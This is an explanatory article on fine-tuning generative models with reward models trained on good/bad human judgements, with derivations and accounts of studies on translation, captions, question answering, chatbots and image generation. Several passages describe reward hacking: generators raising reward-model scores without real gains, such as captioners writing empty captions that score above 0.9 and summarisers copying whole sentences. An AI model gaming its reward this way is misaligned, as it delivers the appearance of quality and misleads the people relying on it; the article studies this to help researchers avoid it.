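# Fine-tuning a generative model with a reward model trained on good/bad human judgements

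## How the method works and the terms it uses

A generative model produces an output, such as a sentence, a picture or a stretch of sound, in response to an input. Its developers can improve it using only people's judgements of whether each output is good or bad. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these judgements. The developers then fine-tune the generative model, which means training it further, so that it produces more outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is so named because its score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores for the results.

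The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Much RLHF work uses comparison labels, where a person picks the better of two outputs for the same input. In this method, a person instead judges a single output as good or bad. These judgements are most useful where people can recognise a good output but nobody has written down the correct ones.

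### The three stages

In a hypothetical example, a company has trained a translation program on French newspaper articles paired with professional English translations, and restaurant owners now want to use it to translate their menus. The program is the generator. Newspaper articles are its source domain, the kind of data it first trained on, and menus are its target domain, the new kind it must now handle. A correct English translation of a text is a reference output. The company has thousands of these for newspaper articles but none for menus.

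The method begins by running the generator on a few thousand menu lines and showing the results to bilingual waiters, who tap good or bad. Each tap is a good/bad label, which records one person's verdict on one output. For example, the generator usually translates "langue de bœuf" (ox tongue) as "language of beef", because "langue" is also the French for "language", and the waiter taps bad.

The company then trains the reward model on the taps. The model takes the French line and an English translation and estimates the probability that a waiter would tap "good".

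In the last stage, the company retrains the generator. The generator produces renderings for menu lines that no waiter has seen, the reward model scores each one, and a training rule adjusts the generator to make high-scoring renderings more probable. The rule may be reward-weighted likelihood, which makes each sampled output more probable in proportion to its score, or a policy gradient, which makes outputs that score above a baseline more probable and the rest less probable. The company can then show the waiters a batch from the retrained generator and repeat the process.

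Asking people to judge every output would be too expensive and slow, according to *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI experiment that fine-tuned a version of the language model GPT-2 on 2 million sampled outputs per run. People had supplied about 5,000 judgements for continuing a story in a given style and 60,000 for summarising news articles or Reddit posts, so the reward model scored about 400 outputs per human judgement on the style task and about 33 on the summaries. Labellers picked the best of four outputs rather than judging each one good or bad, but the method had the same three stages.

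### What "without labelled target data" means

In machine learning, a label usually means the correct answer for an input. The menu company has as many target inputs as the restaurants send, and verdicts on some of the generator's outputs for those inputs, but it has no correct answers, or reference outputs, in the target domain.

Ordinary supervised training cannot use good/bad judgements alone, because it works by raising the probability of a reference output. Labelling the translation "language of beef" as bad does not supply the correct translation, "ox tongue". The label applies only to what the generator has already produced, so the generator must also produce any better translation. Ziegler and colleagues chose to work under the same restriction. Their summarisation datasets included human-written summaries, but the models they trained purely on reward used only the articles and posts.

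### The reward model as a classifier

The survey *Bridging the Gap* defines good/bad feedback as a function that takes an input and an output and returns 0 or 1. It calls this a simplification because people disagree about the same output. A reward model for good/bad labels can represent some of that disagreement by returning p(good | input, output), the probability of *good* given this input and this output. If seven waiters in ten would accept a rendering, the ideal score is 0.7.

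Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the score p lies from the verdict h, where h is 1 for good and 0 for bad. Two losses are common:

cross-entropy = −[h · log p + (1 − h) · log(1 − p)]

squared error = (p − h)²

Suppose a waiter has marked a rendering good. If the reward model scores it 0.9, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the squared error is 0.01. If the reward model scores it 0.1, the cross-entropy is about 2.30 and the squared error is 0.81. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all the collected verdicts.

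Squared error and cross-entropy have the same ideal solution. For the rendering that seven waiters in ten accept, a score of 0.7 gives the lowest average loss under either. But cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily. As the score of a good output approaches zero, squared error approaches 1, while cross-entropy grows without limit and is already 4.6 at a score of 0.01. This difference matters later in the procedure because developers often use the logarithm of p as the reward, and on a logarithmic scale the step from 0.01 to 0.1 is as large as the step from 0.1 to 1.

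For text, the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer. In one version that Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the extra layer outputs a number for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the model averages these numbers and converts the average into a probability. Lambert presents this design for correct/incorrect labels on answers to problems, and notes that each sample has its own label, so a second output for the same input isn't needed. Good/bad judgements also label each output separately.

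### The penalty for moving away from the old generator

Re-training the generator only for the highest average reward fails even with a flawless reward model, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains. The best solution is then a generator that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or spreads it over the outputs that tie for first place, so all other variety is lost.

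The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the generator's output distribution away from where it started. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has departed from another:

KL(new ‖ old) = the sum, over all outputs y, of new(y | x) · log[new(y | x) / old(y | x)]

Here x is the input, and old and new are the generator's probabilities before and after fine-tuning. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. It becomes large when the new generator often produces something that the old one almost never did. Fine-tuning then maximises

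average reward − β · KL(new ‖ old)

where the coefficient β (beta) sets the price of departure. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the outputs, and it holds the generator within the range where the reward model is still valid. In their story task it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers, who judged only style, did not check.

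This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Put both terms under one average over the new generator's outputs, so that the quantity to maximise becomes the average of r − β · log(new/old), with r for the reward. Since r equals β · log exp(r/β), the whole expression is −β times the average of log[new / (old · exp(r/β))]. The product old · exp(r/β) is not yet a probability distribution, but dividing it by its own sum over all outputs, Z(x), makes it one. Call that distribution the target. The objective now reads

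β · log Z(x) − β · KL(new ‖ target)

The term with Z(x) does not depend on the new generator. A KL divergence never falls below zero, and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best new generator is the target itself:

new(y | x) = old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). Ziegler and colleagues used this formula in 2019, and Lambert derives it line by line. The formula holds wherever the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that a reward learnt from people and one from an automatic correctness check lead to the same expression.

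### Conditioning the generator on "good"

When the reward is log p(good) and β is 1, exp(reward/β) equals p(good). The new probability of an output is then its old probability times its chance of being good, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Korbak and colleagues show that the result is the old generator conditioned on "good", which is the distribution of its outputs among those that people would accept. Fine-tuning builds this selection into the generator, but one could get the same distribution without fine-tuning by sampling from the old generator and keeping each output with probability p(good).

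Suppose the old generator has three renderings of "langue de bœuf", with these probabilities and scores:

| Rendering | Old probability | p(good) | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "language of beef" | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| "beef tongue" | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| "ox tongue" | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Expected share of good outputs | 0.315 | | 0.66 | 0.80 |

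For β = 1, each output's new probability is its old probability times its score, divided by Z(x), the sum of these products. The products are 0.07, 0.20 and 0.045, so Z(x) is 0.315, which is also the expected share of good outputs from the old generator. With the new probabilities, that share rises to about 0.66. The probability of "ox tongue" almost triples, and the waiters like it slightly better than "beef tongue". It remains much less likely than "beef tongue" because the old generator rarely wrote it.

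Halving β to 0.5 squares each score before the multiplication, which widens the gaps between them. The probability of "language of beef" falls almost to zero. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to "ox tongue", the rendering with the highest score. A fourth rendering with an old probability of zero would stay at zero for every β, however good it was, because multiplying zero by any score gives zero.

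With β = 1, the new probabilities in the table give the highest possible average reward minus KL penalty, −1.16. Leaving the generator unchanged gives −1.67. A generator that always wrote "ox tongue" would get almost the highest possible reward, but its KL penalty of 3.0 would bring the total down to −3.10.

The numbers depend on using the logarithm. With the raw score p(good) as the reward and β still at 1, the same three renderings end at about 0.53, 0.38 and 0.08, and the expected share of good outputs reaches only 0.44. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the related case in which the reward is a bare 0 or 1 from a checker. If the old generator's share of valid outputs is A, the new share is

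A · exp(1/β) / [1 − A + A · exp(1/β)]

A generator that starts at 10 per cent valid outputs needs a β of about 0.23 to reach 90 per cent, while one that starts at 50 per cent needs about 0.45. The same β can therefore produce quite different results in different projects. With a 0/1 reward, fine-tuning becomes equivalent to conditioning on "valid" only in the limit as β approaches zero. With log p(good) as the reward, the two are equivalent at β = 1, and any smaller value favours high-scoring outputs more strongly than conditioning would.

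### From the formula to a real generator

The formula gives the best of all possible distributions, but a real generator can represent only some of them, and training may not find the best of those. Ziegler and colleagues measured this training shortfall in 2019. They replaced the human labellers with a program that scored how positive a text was, which let them estimate the true optimum. After 2 million samples their generator was still well below that optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

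The other gap, which arises when the generator cannot represent the conditioned distribution, can do more harm. Dymetman built a toy generator of three-symbol sequences in which each symbol could depend only on the one before it, and rewarded sequences whose first and last symbols matched. Nine of the 27 possible sequences qualified. At β = 0.2 the fine-tuned generator put 97 per cent of its probability on three of the nine, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on one. This happened because a generator that almost always produces the same rewarded sequence is easy to represent and scores almost perfectly. Dymetman offers this as a qualitative prediction for large language models but does not claim to have proved it.

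The practical benefit of the explicit penalty is debatable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that the penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the generator has moved a set distance. For the same distance, the penalty raised the reward-model score but did not improve real quality. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still used the penalty as of 2026, but many developers of reasoning models dropped it because their rewards come from checkable answers and are harder to exploit.

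### What must hold for the method to work

The mathematics holds for any reward, including a worthless one. Fine-tuning improves the generator only if the human judgements reflect what people want, the reward model stays accurate on the outputs it scores during fine-tuning, and the generator already produces some good outputs.

Fine-tuning on verdicts can change traits of the outputs that nobody meant to change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, at the optimum above, the change in the average of any trait equals the trait's covariance with exp(reward/β) under the old generator, divided by Z(x). In the menu example, no waiter objected to the word "beef", but the share of renderings that contain it falls from 0.95 to 0.86 at β = 1 because it appeared more often in bad renderings than in good ones.

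The same thing happened on a larger scale with the summaries of Ziegler and colleagues. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and the fine-tuned models copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news articles. The copied summaries were mostly accurate, but the labellers preferred them to the human-written reference summaries in 96 and 84 per cent of cases respectively. The researchers took this as a sign that some labellers were checking for copying because it was quick. Seven years later, Lambert still treats the human-derived reward as a stand-in that at best correlates with how useful the system is.

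A reward model can also go wrong when the verdicts are sound, because it learns from the old generator's outputs and then has to score the new one's. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives an identity for how much is lost by optimising a mistaken reward. Every average in it is taken over the new generator's outputs, so accuracy on the old outputs does not guarantee a good result. Suppose that waiters would actually accept "ox tongue" only one time in ten, but the reward model scores it 0.9. The mistake is easy to miss because the old generator wrote those words only once in twenty tries. The true share of good outputs starts at 0.275, rises to 0.54 at β = 1 and 0.64 at β = 0.5, then falls to 0.33 at β = 0.05 and approaches 0.10 as β approaches zero. The share that the reward model predicts rises throughout, from 0.66 to 0.90. Researchers use the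 term "reward hacking" for a rise in the reward model's score without an improvement in what people wanted.

One defence is to collect fresh verdicts on the new generator's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training in some runs and found that this helped with summaries but made no difference to the simpler style tasks. Because continuous collection was hard to manage, they recommended collecting a new batch of labels after each round of fine-tuning.

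The generator must already succeed sometimes, because the method multiplies by each output's old probability. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives conditions under which true quality is sure to rise fast in a simplified model of training. Good outputs must score above the generator's current average, β must not be too large, and the generator must start with little probability on bad outputs that the reward model overrates.

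Sampling makes the requirement stricter, because training can reinforce only the outputs that are sampled. Lambert notes that in training on checkable answers, a problem gives no learning signal if the starting model always or never solves it, since all its attempts earn the same reward. Many developers therefore sample several answers to each problem beforehand, for instance sixteen, and keep the problems that the model solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time. If a generator gets a certain kind of menu line right once in twenty tries, the chance that sixteen samples include a good rendering is a little more than half. If it gets the line right once in a thousand tries, the chance is below 2 per cent.

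## Until 2022: ratings of translations, captions, answers and chat replies

The idea of training a model to predict human approval comes from research on agents, programs that choose one action after another. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. TAMER turns these signals into numbers and fits a regression model to them, as the survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) describes. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Some other methods add a person's feedback to the rewards from the task, but a TAMER agent can learn from that feedback alone, as *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes.

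Because people react with a delay, TAMER also has to match each signal to the recent action it refers to. According to *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019), TAMER ignores an action's later consequences because Knox and Stone assumed that trainers had already considered them when judging the action.

A TAMER agent uses its model of the trainer to choose each action. A translation program has too many possible sentences to score them all, so language researchers mostly used human judgements to change the generator itself. Some used the judgements directly as the reward, which limits training to outputs that a person has judged. Others trained a reward model, which can also score new outputs but may score them wrongly.

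### Star ratings from shoppers

eBay translated English product titles into Spanish. Shoppers who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and could rate the translation out of five stars. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve a translation model with about 148,000 of these ratings, which covered 69,412 titles. They averaged the ratings of any title that had more than one. Half of the titles had five stars.

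The researchers wanted their generator to translate product titles, but they had first trained it on 2.7 million sentence pairs of general text, including film subtitles, with no product titles among them. They did use 1,619 titles with reference translations to decide when to stop this initial training. The shoppers had rated translations by eBay's production system, so the generator had to learn from ratings of another system's translations.

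One training rule used the star ratings directly as the reward, with their running average as the baseline. Another added a reward model, a neural network that predicted the rating from the English title and its translation. The generator sampled five translations of each title, and the reward model scored these too, although no shopper had seen them.

The table gives two measures of quality. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, and TER measures how much editing the translation would need to match the reference.

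| Training signal | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Stars as the reward | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| Randomised stars as the reward | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Stars plus a reward model | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| All of the production system's rated translations as references | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| Only those with five stars | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |

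Random star ratings worked as well as the shoppers' real ones, so the generator learnt nothing useful from their opinions. Adding the reward model left BLEU almost unchanged and made TER worse. Yet the predicted rating of the generator's translations rose by 1.49 from 53.93 in a small case of reward hacking, because the reward model gave high scores to translations with serious errors.

The large gains in the last three rows did not come from the ratings either. For these rows, the researchers used the production system's translations as reference outputs. Keeping only the five-star translations gave about the same result as a random selection, in which 55 per cent had five stars. The generator improved because it was trained on another system's translations of product titles, however shoppers had rated them.

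The main problem was the ratings. On held-out titles, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the stars. The same type of network reached 0.88 when trained on automatically computed BLEU scores, so it could learn a consistent signal. Three bilingual annotators then re-rated 1,000 titles. They agreed poorly with one another (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their average ratings showed no correlation with the shoppers'. For example, the translated title of a bean-seed listing got one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the annotators. Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out that shoppers were reacting to the picture, the product or the purchase.

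Three other annotators had the easier task of agreeing or disagreeing with 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings. They agreed with only 42.3 per cent, but their kappa was 0.45. Kreutzer examined the reliability of ratings further in a separate 2018 study.

eBay's search logs were more useful. When a shopper typed a Spanish query and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded translations for containing the words of the query. This reward is a fixed formula, so it can score any translation without a learned reward model. On test searches, the measure of matching words rose from 46.0 to 68.1 per cent. BLEU reached 34.52, but training on the clicked titles without this reward had already brought it to 34.39. The formula also had an obvious loophole, since a translation consisting only of query words would score perfectly. The researchers therefore combined the reward with ordinary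 training on the clicked titles.

### Yes/no ratings of captions

Google researchers got a more dependable signal by asking several people a simpler question. Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations*, showed volunteers a photograph with a machine-written caption and asked whether the caption was good. Volunteers could answer yes or no, or skip. The researchers collected ten responses per caption, dropped captions with more than two skips, and rounded the share of yes answers to the nearest eighth. The full collection has about 600,000 good/bad labels. A single label is weak evidence of a caption's quality, but the average of eight to ten is a usable estimate of p(good).

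To check the ratings, the researchers had different groups of ten people judge the same 509 captions four weeks apart. The average score hardly changed, and 85 per cent of the captions moved by no more than 0.25. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.212, close to the 0.22 that chance alone would produce between two random groups of ten if half of all people would accept a caption. The volunteers were therefore consistent as a population, but the score of any one caption was imprecise. For example, two captioning systems wrote "people walking along the beach" for the same photograph, and the caption scored 0.25 with one group and 0.5 with another.

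Levinboim and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings. For images outside the training set, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the human ratings. A similar model trained only to match images with their captions reached 0.25.

They also tested the reward model as a filter on 2,700 images from a different source, with professional raters as judges. The filter shows only captions that score above a threshold. When the threshold was high enough for 80 per cent of the captions shown to be at least partly correct and somewhat helpful, the filter showed 71 per cent of all captions of that quality. The model without ratings showed 21 per cent of them under the same 80 per cent requirement.

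In *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* (2019), Seo, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a caption generator on these ratings. The generator had first trained on 3.3 million web images, with captions taken from the text attached to each image on its web page. They report fine-tuning on about 130,000 rated captions, but the published collection holds only about 65,000.

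They compared two policy gradients. One used a reward model similar to that of Levinboim and colleagues to score captions that the generator had just sampled. The other used the human ratings directly and trained only on captions that people had rated. Other systems had written these captions, so the rule corrected for how likely the generator was to write them itself:

weight on a caption = [p(caption | image) / q(caption | image)] · (rating − average rating)

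Here p is the generator's current probability of writing the caption, and q is the probability with which the training procedure draws it. If the average rating is 0.6, a caption rated 0.25 has a negative weight, so training makes it less probable. This effect is strongest when p is high and close to zero when p is very low. In both versions, the researchers continued training on the original web captions to keep the generator from changing too much.

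New raters judged captions for 1,000 images not in the ratings data, with six raters per caption. They accepted 66.2 per cent of the starting generator's captions and 68.4 per cent after fine-tuning directly on the human ratings, with margins of error of about 0.6 points. Fine-tuning with the reward model gave 66.0 per cent, no better than the starting generator. In side-by-side comparisons, professional raters also found the captions from direct fine-tuning more informative, more correct and slightly more fluent than the starting generator's, although the volunteers had never rated these qualities separately.

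The bad labels mattered a great deal. When Seo and colleagues added only the well-rated captions to the ordinary training data, they found no significant gain. Similar generators had written those captions, so the new generator already assigned them high probability. More than half of its captions stayed exactly the same, compared with fewer than 16 per cent when the bad labels were included.

The reward model failed on captions unlike any in its training data. When the researchers gave its scores a very large weight in training, the generator wrote the same malformed caption for every image, such as an empty string or a single full stop. The reward model scored these captions above 0.9. Its training data consisted of captions that real systems had written and people had judged, so it included no empty captions labelled as bad. Special rules against some of these outputs did not solve the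 problem.

The ratings carried over to unseen images, both when a reward model predicted them and when the generator learnt from them directly, but not to unfamiliar kinds of captions. Seo and colleagues cautioned that their comparison might not be definitive. It was also slightly uneven, because the reward model took up so much memory that they had to cut the batch size to a quarter for the version that used it.

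Later captioning work returned to models of human feedback, partly because direct feedback requires new annotations each time. *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time* (2025) trains a model to predict how people would rewrite a caption, and applies its rewrites at inference time rather than while training the caption generator.

### Yes/no feedback on answers in a new domain

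If users can judge every output as it appears, the generator can learn without a reward model. In extractive question answering, the generator receives a question and a paragraph, and marks a phrase in the paragraph as the answer. The task suits this arrangement because a user can see the marked phrase in context and say whether it is right. The generator does not compose text, but it still has many possible outputs, since a paragraph of 100 words contains 5,050 possible phrases.

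*Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) tested whether such feedback could adapt a system to a new domain. In bandit learning, the learner sees a reward only for the output it chose. A program simulated the users by comparing each phrase the system marked with the known answer, and returned a reward of 1 for an exact match and −0.1 for anything else. A policy gradient method trained the system directly on these rewards.

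The researchers used six question-answering datasets. They trained the generator on all of one dataset, the source, and then gave it only verdicts on its answers to questions from another, the target. F1, which measures word overlap with the known answer on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by more than 2 points in 22 of the 30 combinations of source and target. The table shows the results for a generator first trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

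| Target domain | F1 before feedback | F1 after feedback | F1 with full training on reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.7 | 75.9 | 80.0 |
| Natural Questions | 61.0 | 71.8 | 81.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 62.0 | 71.0 |
| TriviaQA | 67.6 | 67.9 | 78.6 |
| SearchQA | 23.5 | 4.2 | 83.8 |

On HotpotQA, training on yes/no verdicts closed more than two-thirds of the gap to a generator trained on the reference answers. On Natural Questions, it closed about half. The generator trained on verdicts came close to its final score on both datasets after a quarter of the feedback.

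Training clearly failed on SearchQA. TriviaQA and SearchQA match questions to web pages automatically, so the recorded answer is sometimes the wrong phrase, and the simulated user then gives a wrong verdict. On SearchQA the generator also gave few correct answers at the start, so training had little to reinforce.

However, a low starting score did not always prevent learning. A generator trained on TriviaQA scored only 0.2 on HotpotQA at first but reached 73 after feedback, and Gao and colleagues repeated this result with other starting models. The penalty for wrong answers may explain this, because the generator always gave its most probable answer, and repeated penalties could make a wrong answer less probable until another phrase replaced it.

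The researchers also tested how much the method depended on accurate verdicts and on the generator's initial training, which used a few reference answers from the same dataset. Reversing 8 per cent of the verdicts at random did little harm where the method worked with accurate verdicts. Reversing 20 per cent could make it fail if the generator had first trained on only 64 reference answers. With accurate verdicts, generators that started from 64 answers improved from 18.0 to 81.6 F1 on SQuAD but fell from 34.4 to 3.1 on SearchQA.

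In most of the domain changes, updating the generator continually worked better than collecting all the verdicts first. Collecting them first worked better in only 4 of the 30 combinations. With continual updates, the later verdicts are on answers from a generator that has already partly adapted.

The simulated user was stricter than a person would be, since it rejected an answer that was one word too long. Its errors were also easier to cope with, because they were random reversals. The researchers acknowledged that real people's mistakes are probably more systematic, and the eBay ratings had shown how damaging systematic mistakes can be.

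In the follow-up study, *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) had real users ask questions and give feedback on the system's answers, then updated the system before the next round. According to their conference poster, the main experiment ran for nine rounds of 200 examples, and users could mark an answer as correct, partially correct or wrong. Over thousands of interactions in several set-ups, the system improved and showed potential for adapting to new domains.

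Yes/no feedback can also help to choose among existing systems. *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering* (2023) describes a method for a developer who has several models from different source domains. At each step, it picks the model with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 · ln N / n)

where N is the number of test questions so far and n is how often the method has tried that model. The second term is large for models with few trials, so the method does not dismiss a model after a few unlucky answers. This study simulated its users as well.

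### Good/bad labels and written corrections in chat

A chat reply can be good in many different wordings, so there is no single correct one to check it against. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of feedback on chatbot replies. The researchers, most of them at Meta AI, set up chatbots that could search the internet and paid crowdworkers to talk to them about tasks such as finding a healthy recipe or choosing gravel for a driveway.

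Workers marked each chatbot reply as satisfactory or not. If a reply was unsatisfactory, the worker described the problem in words and chose its type. Depending on the type, they supplied a better search query, selected the useful part of the search results, or wrote a better reply. Xu and colleagues collected more than 210,000 messages from people and chatbots in over 14,000 conversations. In the first round of training data, workers approved 19,868 of 38,523 replies, or about half.

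The reward model was a classifier with 311 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the chatbots. It had first learnt to fill in missing words in Reddit posts. The researchers then trained it to predict from the conversation so far and the chatbot's reply whether the worker had been satisfied.

The classifier's simplest use was re-ranking. The chatbot generated several candidate replies, the classifier scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. People had not judged these candidates, so scoring them required a learned reward model. But re-ranking does not change the generator, and it cannot help when all the candidates are bad.

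Xu and colleagues also used the classifier to fine-tune the chatbot. They generated candidate replies to conversations in the training data, kept the highest-scoring reply to each, and trained the chatbot to produce it. This is a crude form of reward-weighted likelihood in which the best candidate has a weight of one and the rest have a weight of zero.

A third technique, DIRECTOR, builds the classifier into the generator. An extra output layer estimates whether each possible next token would lead towards a good reply. The chatbot combines this estimate with the token's ordinary probability, so the good/bad labels affect the choice of every token and not just the choice between finished replies.

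The table gives the percentage of replies that human judges found good, for two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters.

| Feedback and method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Good/bad labels, re-ranking | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Good/bad labels, fine-tuning on the best candidate | 36.4 | not reported |
| Good/bad labels, DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Written corrections of replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
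| Corrections of individual steps, such as the search query | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Good/bad labels and corrections of steps, DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Written corrections worked better than good/bad labels on BlenderBot 2, but worse on SeeKeR. There were far fewer corrections than labels, because workers labelled every reply but wrote a better one only when the search had not caused the problem. The first round of training data had 6,601 corrections. The researchers could also add approved replies to the corrections for training, so the comparison does not measure the value of corrections alone. Combining labels with corrected steps worked best on both chatbots.

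Fine-tuning on the best candidate, the technique closest to the method of this article, had mixed results. The share of good replies from BlenderBot 2 rose by 3.2 points, but the average rating of its conversations fell from 3.09 to 2.83 out of 5. On tasks absent from the training data, word overlap with the reference replies fell from 15.3 to 14.3. The technique's figures deserve some caution. Xu and colleagues wrote that they had chosen only re-ranking and DIRECTOR for human evaluation because these did better on automatic measures, yet their table of human evaluations also includes this technique.

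A second round of feedback, collected on chatbots already trained on the first, brought a further small gain. For SeeKeR with DIRECTOR, word overlap on the unfamiliar tasks rose from 20.9 to 21.5. The feedback also helped BlenderBot 3, a much larger model with 175 billion parameters. After training that included corrections of the smaller chatbots' steps, 64.8 per cent of its replies were good. BlenderBot 3 did not use the good/bad labels, so this result shows the value of the corrections.

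All the workers were paid and lived in the United States. Xu and colleagues expected that ordinary users would be less willing to write detailed corrections and might even avoid a chatbot that asked for them. They thought lighter feedback might work better in a public product. Later chatbots have thumbs and hearts that users can tap once to rate a reply. Xu and colleagues also warned that some users would give careless or hostile feedback, which could teach a chatbot to give false or toxic replies.

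## 2023 to 2024: good/bad labels on pictures, cell images and sound

In 2023 and early 2024, three groups of researchers collected good/bad labels on generated pictures, sound clips and microscope images of cells. They gave their judges more specific criteria than the studies of translations, captions and chat replies, which asked people whether an output was good overall. For example, one criterion was whether a picture showed the right number of dogs.

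All three generators were diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture or a sound is left. To train one, developers add noise to a real example and adjust the network to predict that noise. Lowering the prediction error, called the training loss, on an example makes the generator more likely to produce something similar.

### Count, colour and background in pictures

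Stable Diffusion turns a written prompt into a picture. Early versions often got details of the prompt wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, used good/bad labels to improve how version 1.5 handled the number of objects, their colour and the background.

The researchers built about 2,700 prompts from lists of nine colours, six numbers, eight backgrounds and 25 objects, and set aside five of the objects for testing. Stable Diffusion made 6 or 60 pictures per prompt, depending on the type of prompt, and 27,528 in total. Two labellers looked at three pictures for the same prompt at a time and marked each one good if it matched the prompt and bad if it didn't. They could skip hard cases.

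| Type of prompt | Pictures | Good (%) | Bad (%) | Skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count ("Three dogs") | 6,480 | 34.4 | 61.0 | 4.6 |
| Colour ("A green colored dog") | 3,480 | 70.4 | 20.8 | 8.8 |
| Background ("A dog on the moon") | 2,400 | 66.9 | 33.1 | 0.0 |
| Combination ("Two blue dogs in the forest") | 15,168 | 35.8 | 59.9 | 4.3 |
| Published total | 27,528 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 5.0 |

Stable Diffusion was much worse at counting than at colours or backgrounds. The four rows imply that about 43 per cent of all the pictures were good, slightly fewer than the published total. Lee and colleagues mention balancing good and bad labels, which may explain the difference.

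### Picking the true prompt

Lee and colleagues built their reward model on CLIP, a pre-trained model that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a text that match get similar embeddings. They added a small network with two layers of 1,024 units, which took the embeddings of a picture and its prompt and returned a score between 0 and 1. They trained it with squared error on about 23,000 of the labelled pictures.

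They also gave the reward model a second task. If a labeller approved a picture for "red dog", then it is a bad picture for "green dog" or "blue dog", and nobody needs to label those pairs. For each approved picture, a program therefore wrote several altered prompts, and the reward model had to pick out the true one. The model's scores determine the probability that it assigns to the true prompt:

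P(true prompt) = exp(r_true / T) / the sum of exp(r / T) over the true and altered prompts

Here r is the reward score of the picture with a given prompt, and T is a constant that Lee and colleagues set to 2. The full training loss was the squared error on the human labels plus half the cross-entropy on this task.

Suppose a picture of a red dog scores 0.9 with the prompt "red dog", 0.3 with "green dog" and 0.2 with "blue dog". The true prompt then gets a probability of 0.41. Even perfect scores of 1, 0 and 0 would raise this only to 0.45, because dividing by 2 shrinks the differences between scores. The loss on this task therefore never reaches zero, and training keeps pushing the score of the true prompt away from the others.

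The researchers tested the reward model on pairs of pictures for the same prompt, checking whether it gave the higher score to the picture people preferred. It did so about 80 per cent of the time on prompts outside its training data, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. CLIP's similarity score was less accurate. The prompt-picking task improved accuracy on both familiar and new prompts, and halving the number of labelled pictures per prompt reduced it.

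### Reward-weighted likelihood

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with reward-weighted likelihood. Their training loss was

average over generated pictures of [−r(x, y) · log new(y | x)] + w · average over original training pictures of [−log new(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y is the picture and new is the probability under the generator in training. In the first term, a generated picture with a score of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with a score of 0.1. The second term is ordinary training on pictures of the kind that Stable Diffusion first learnt from, and the coefficient w sets its weight.

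For a single prompt, it is possible to work out what the first term alone would produce. If the pictures come from the old generator, the term equals the sum over all pictures of −old(y | x) · r(x, y) · log new(y | x). This sum is lowest when

new(y | x) = old(y | x) · r(x, y) / the sum of old · r over all pictures

If r equals p(good), this is the old generator conditioned on "good". Using log p(good) as the reward, with a KL penalty at β = 1, gives the same ideal solution.

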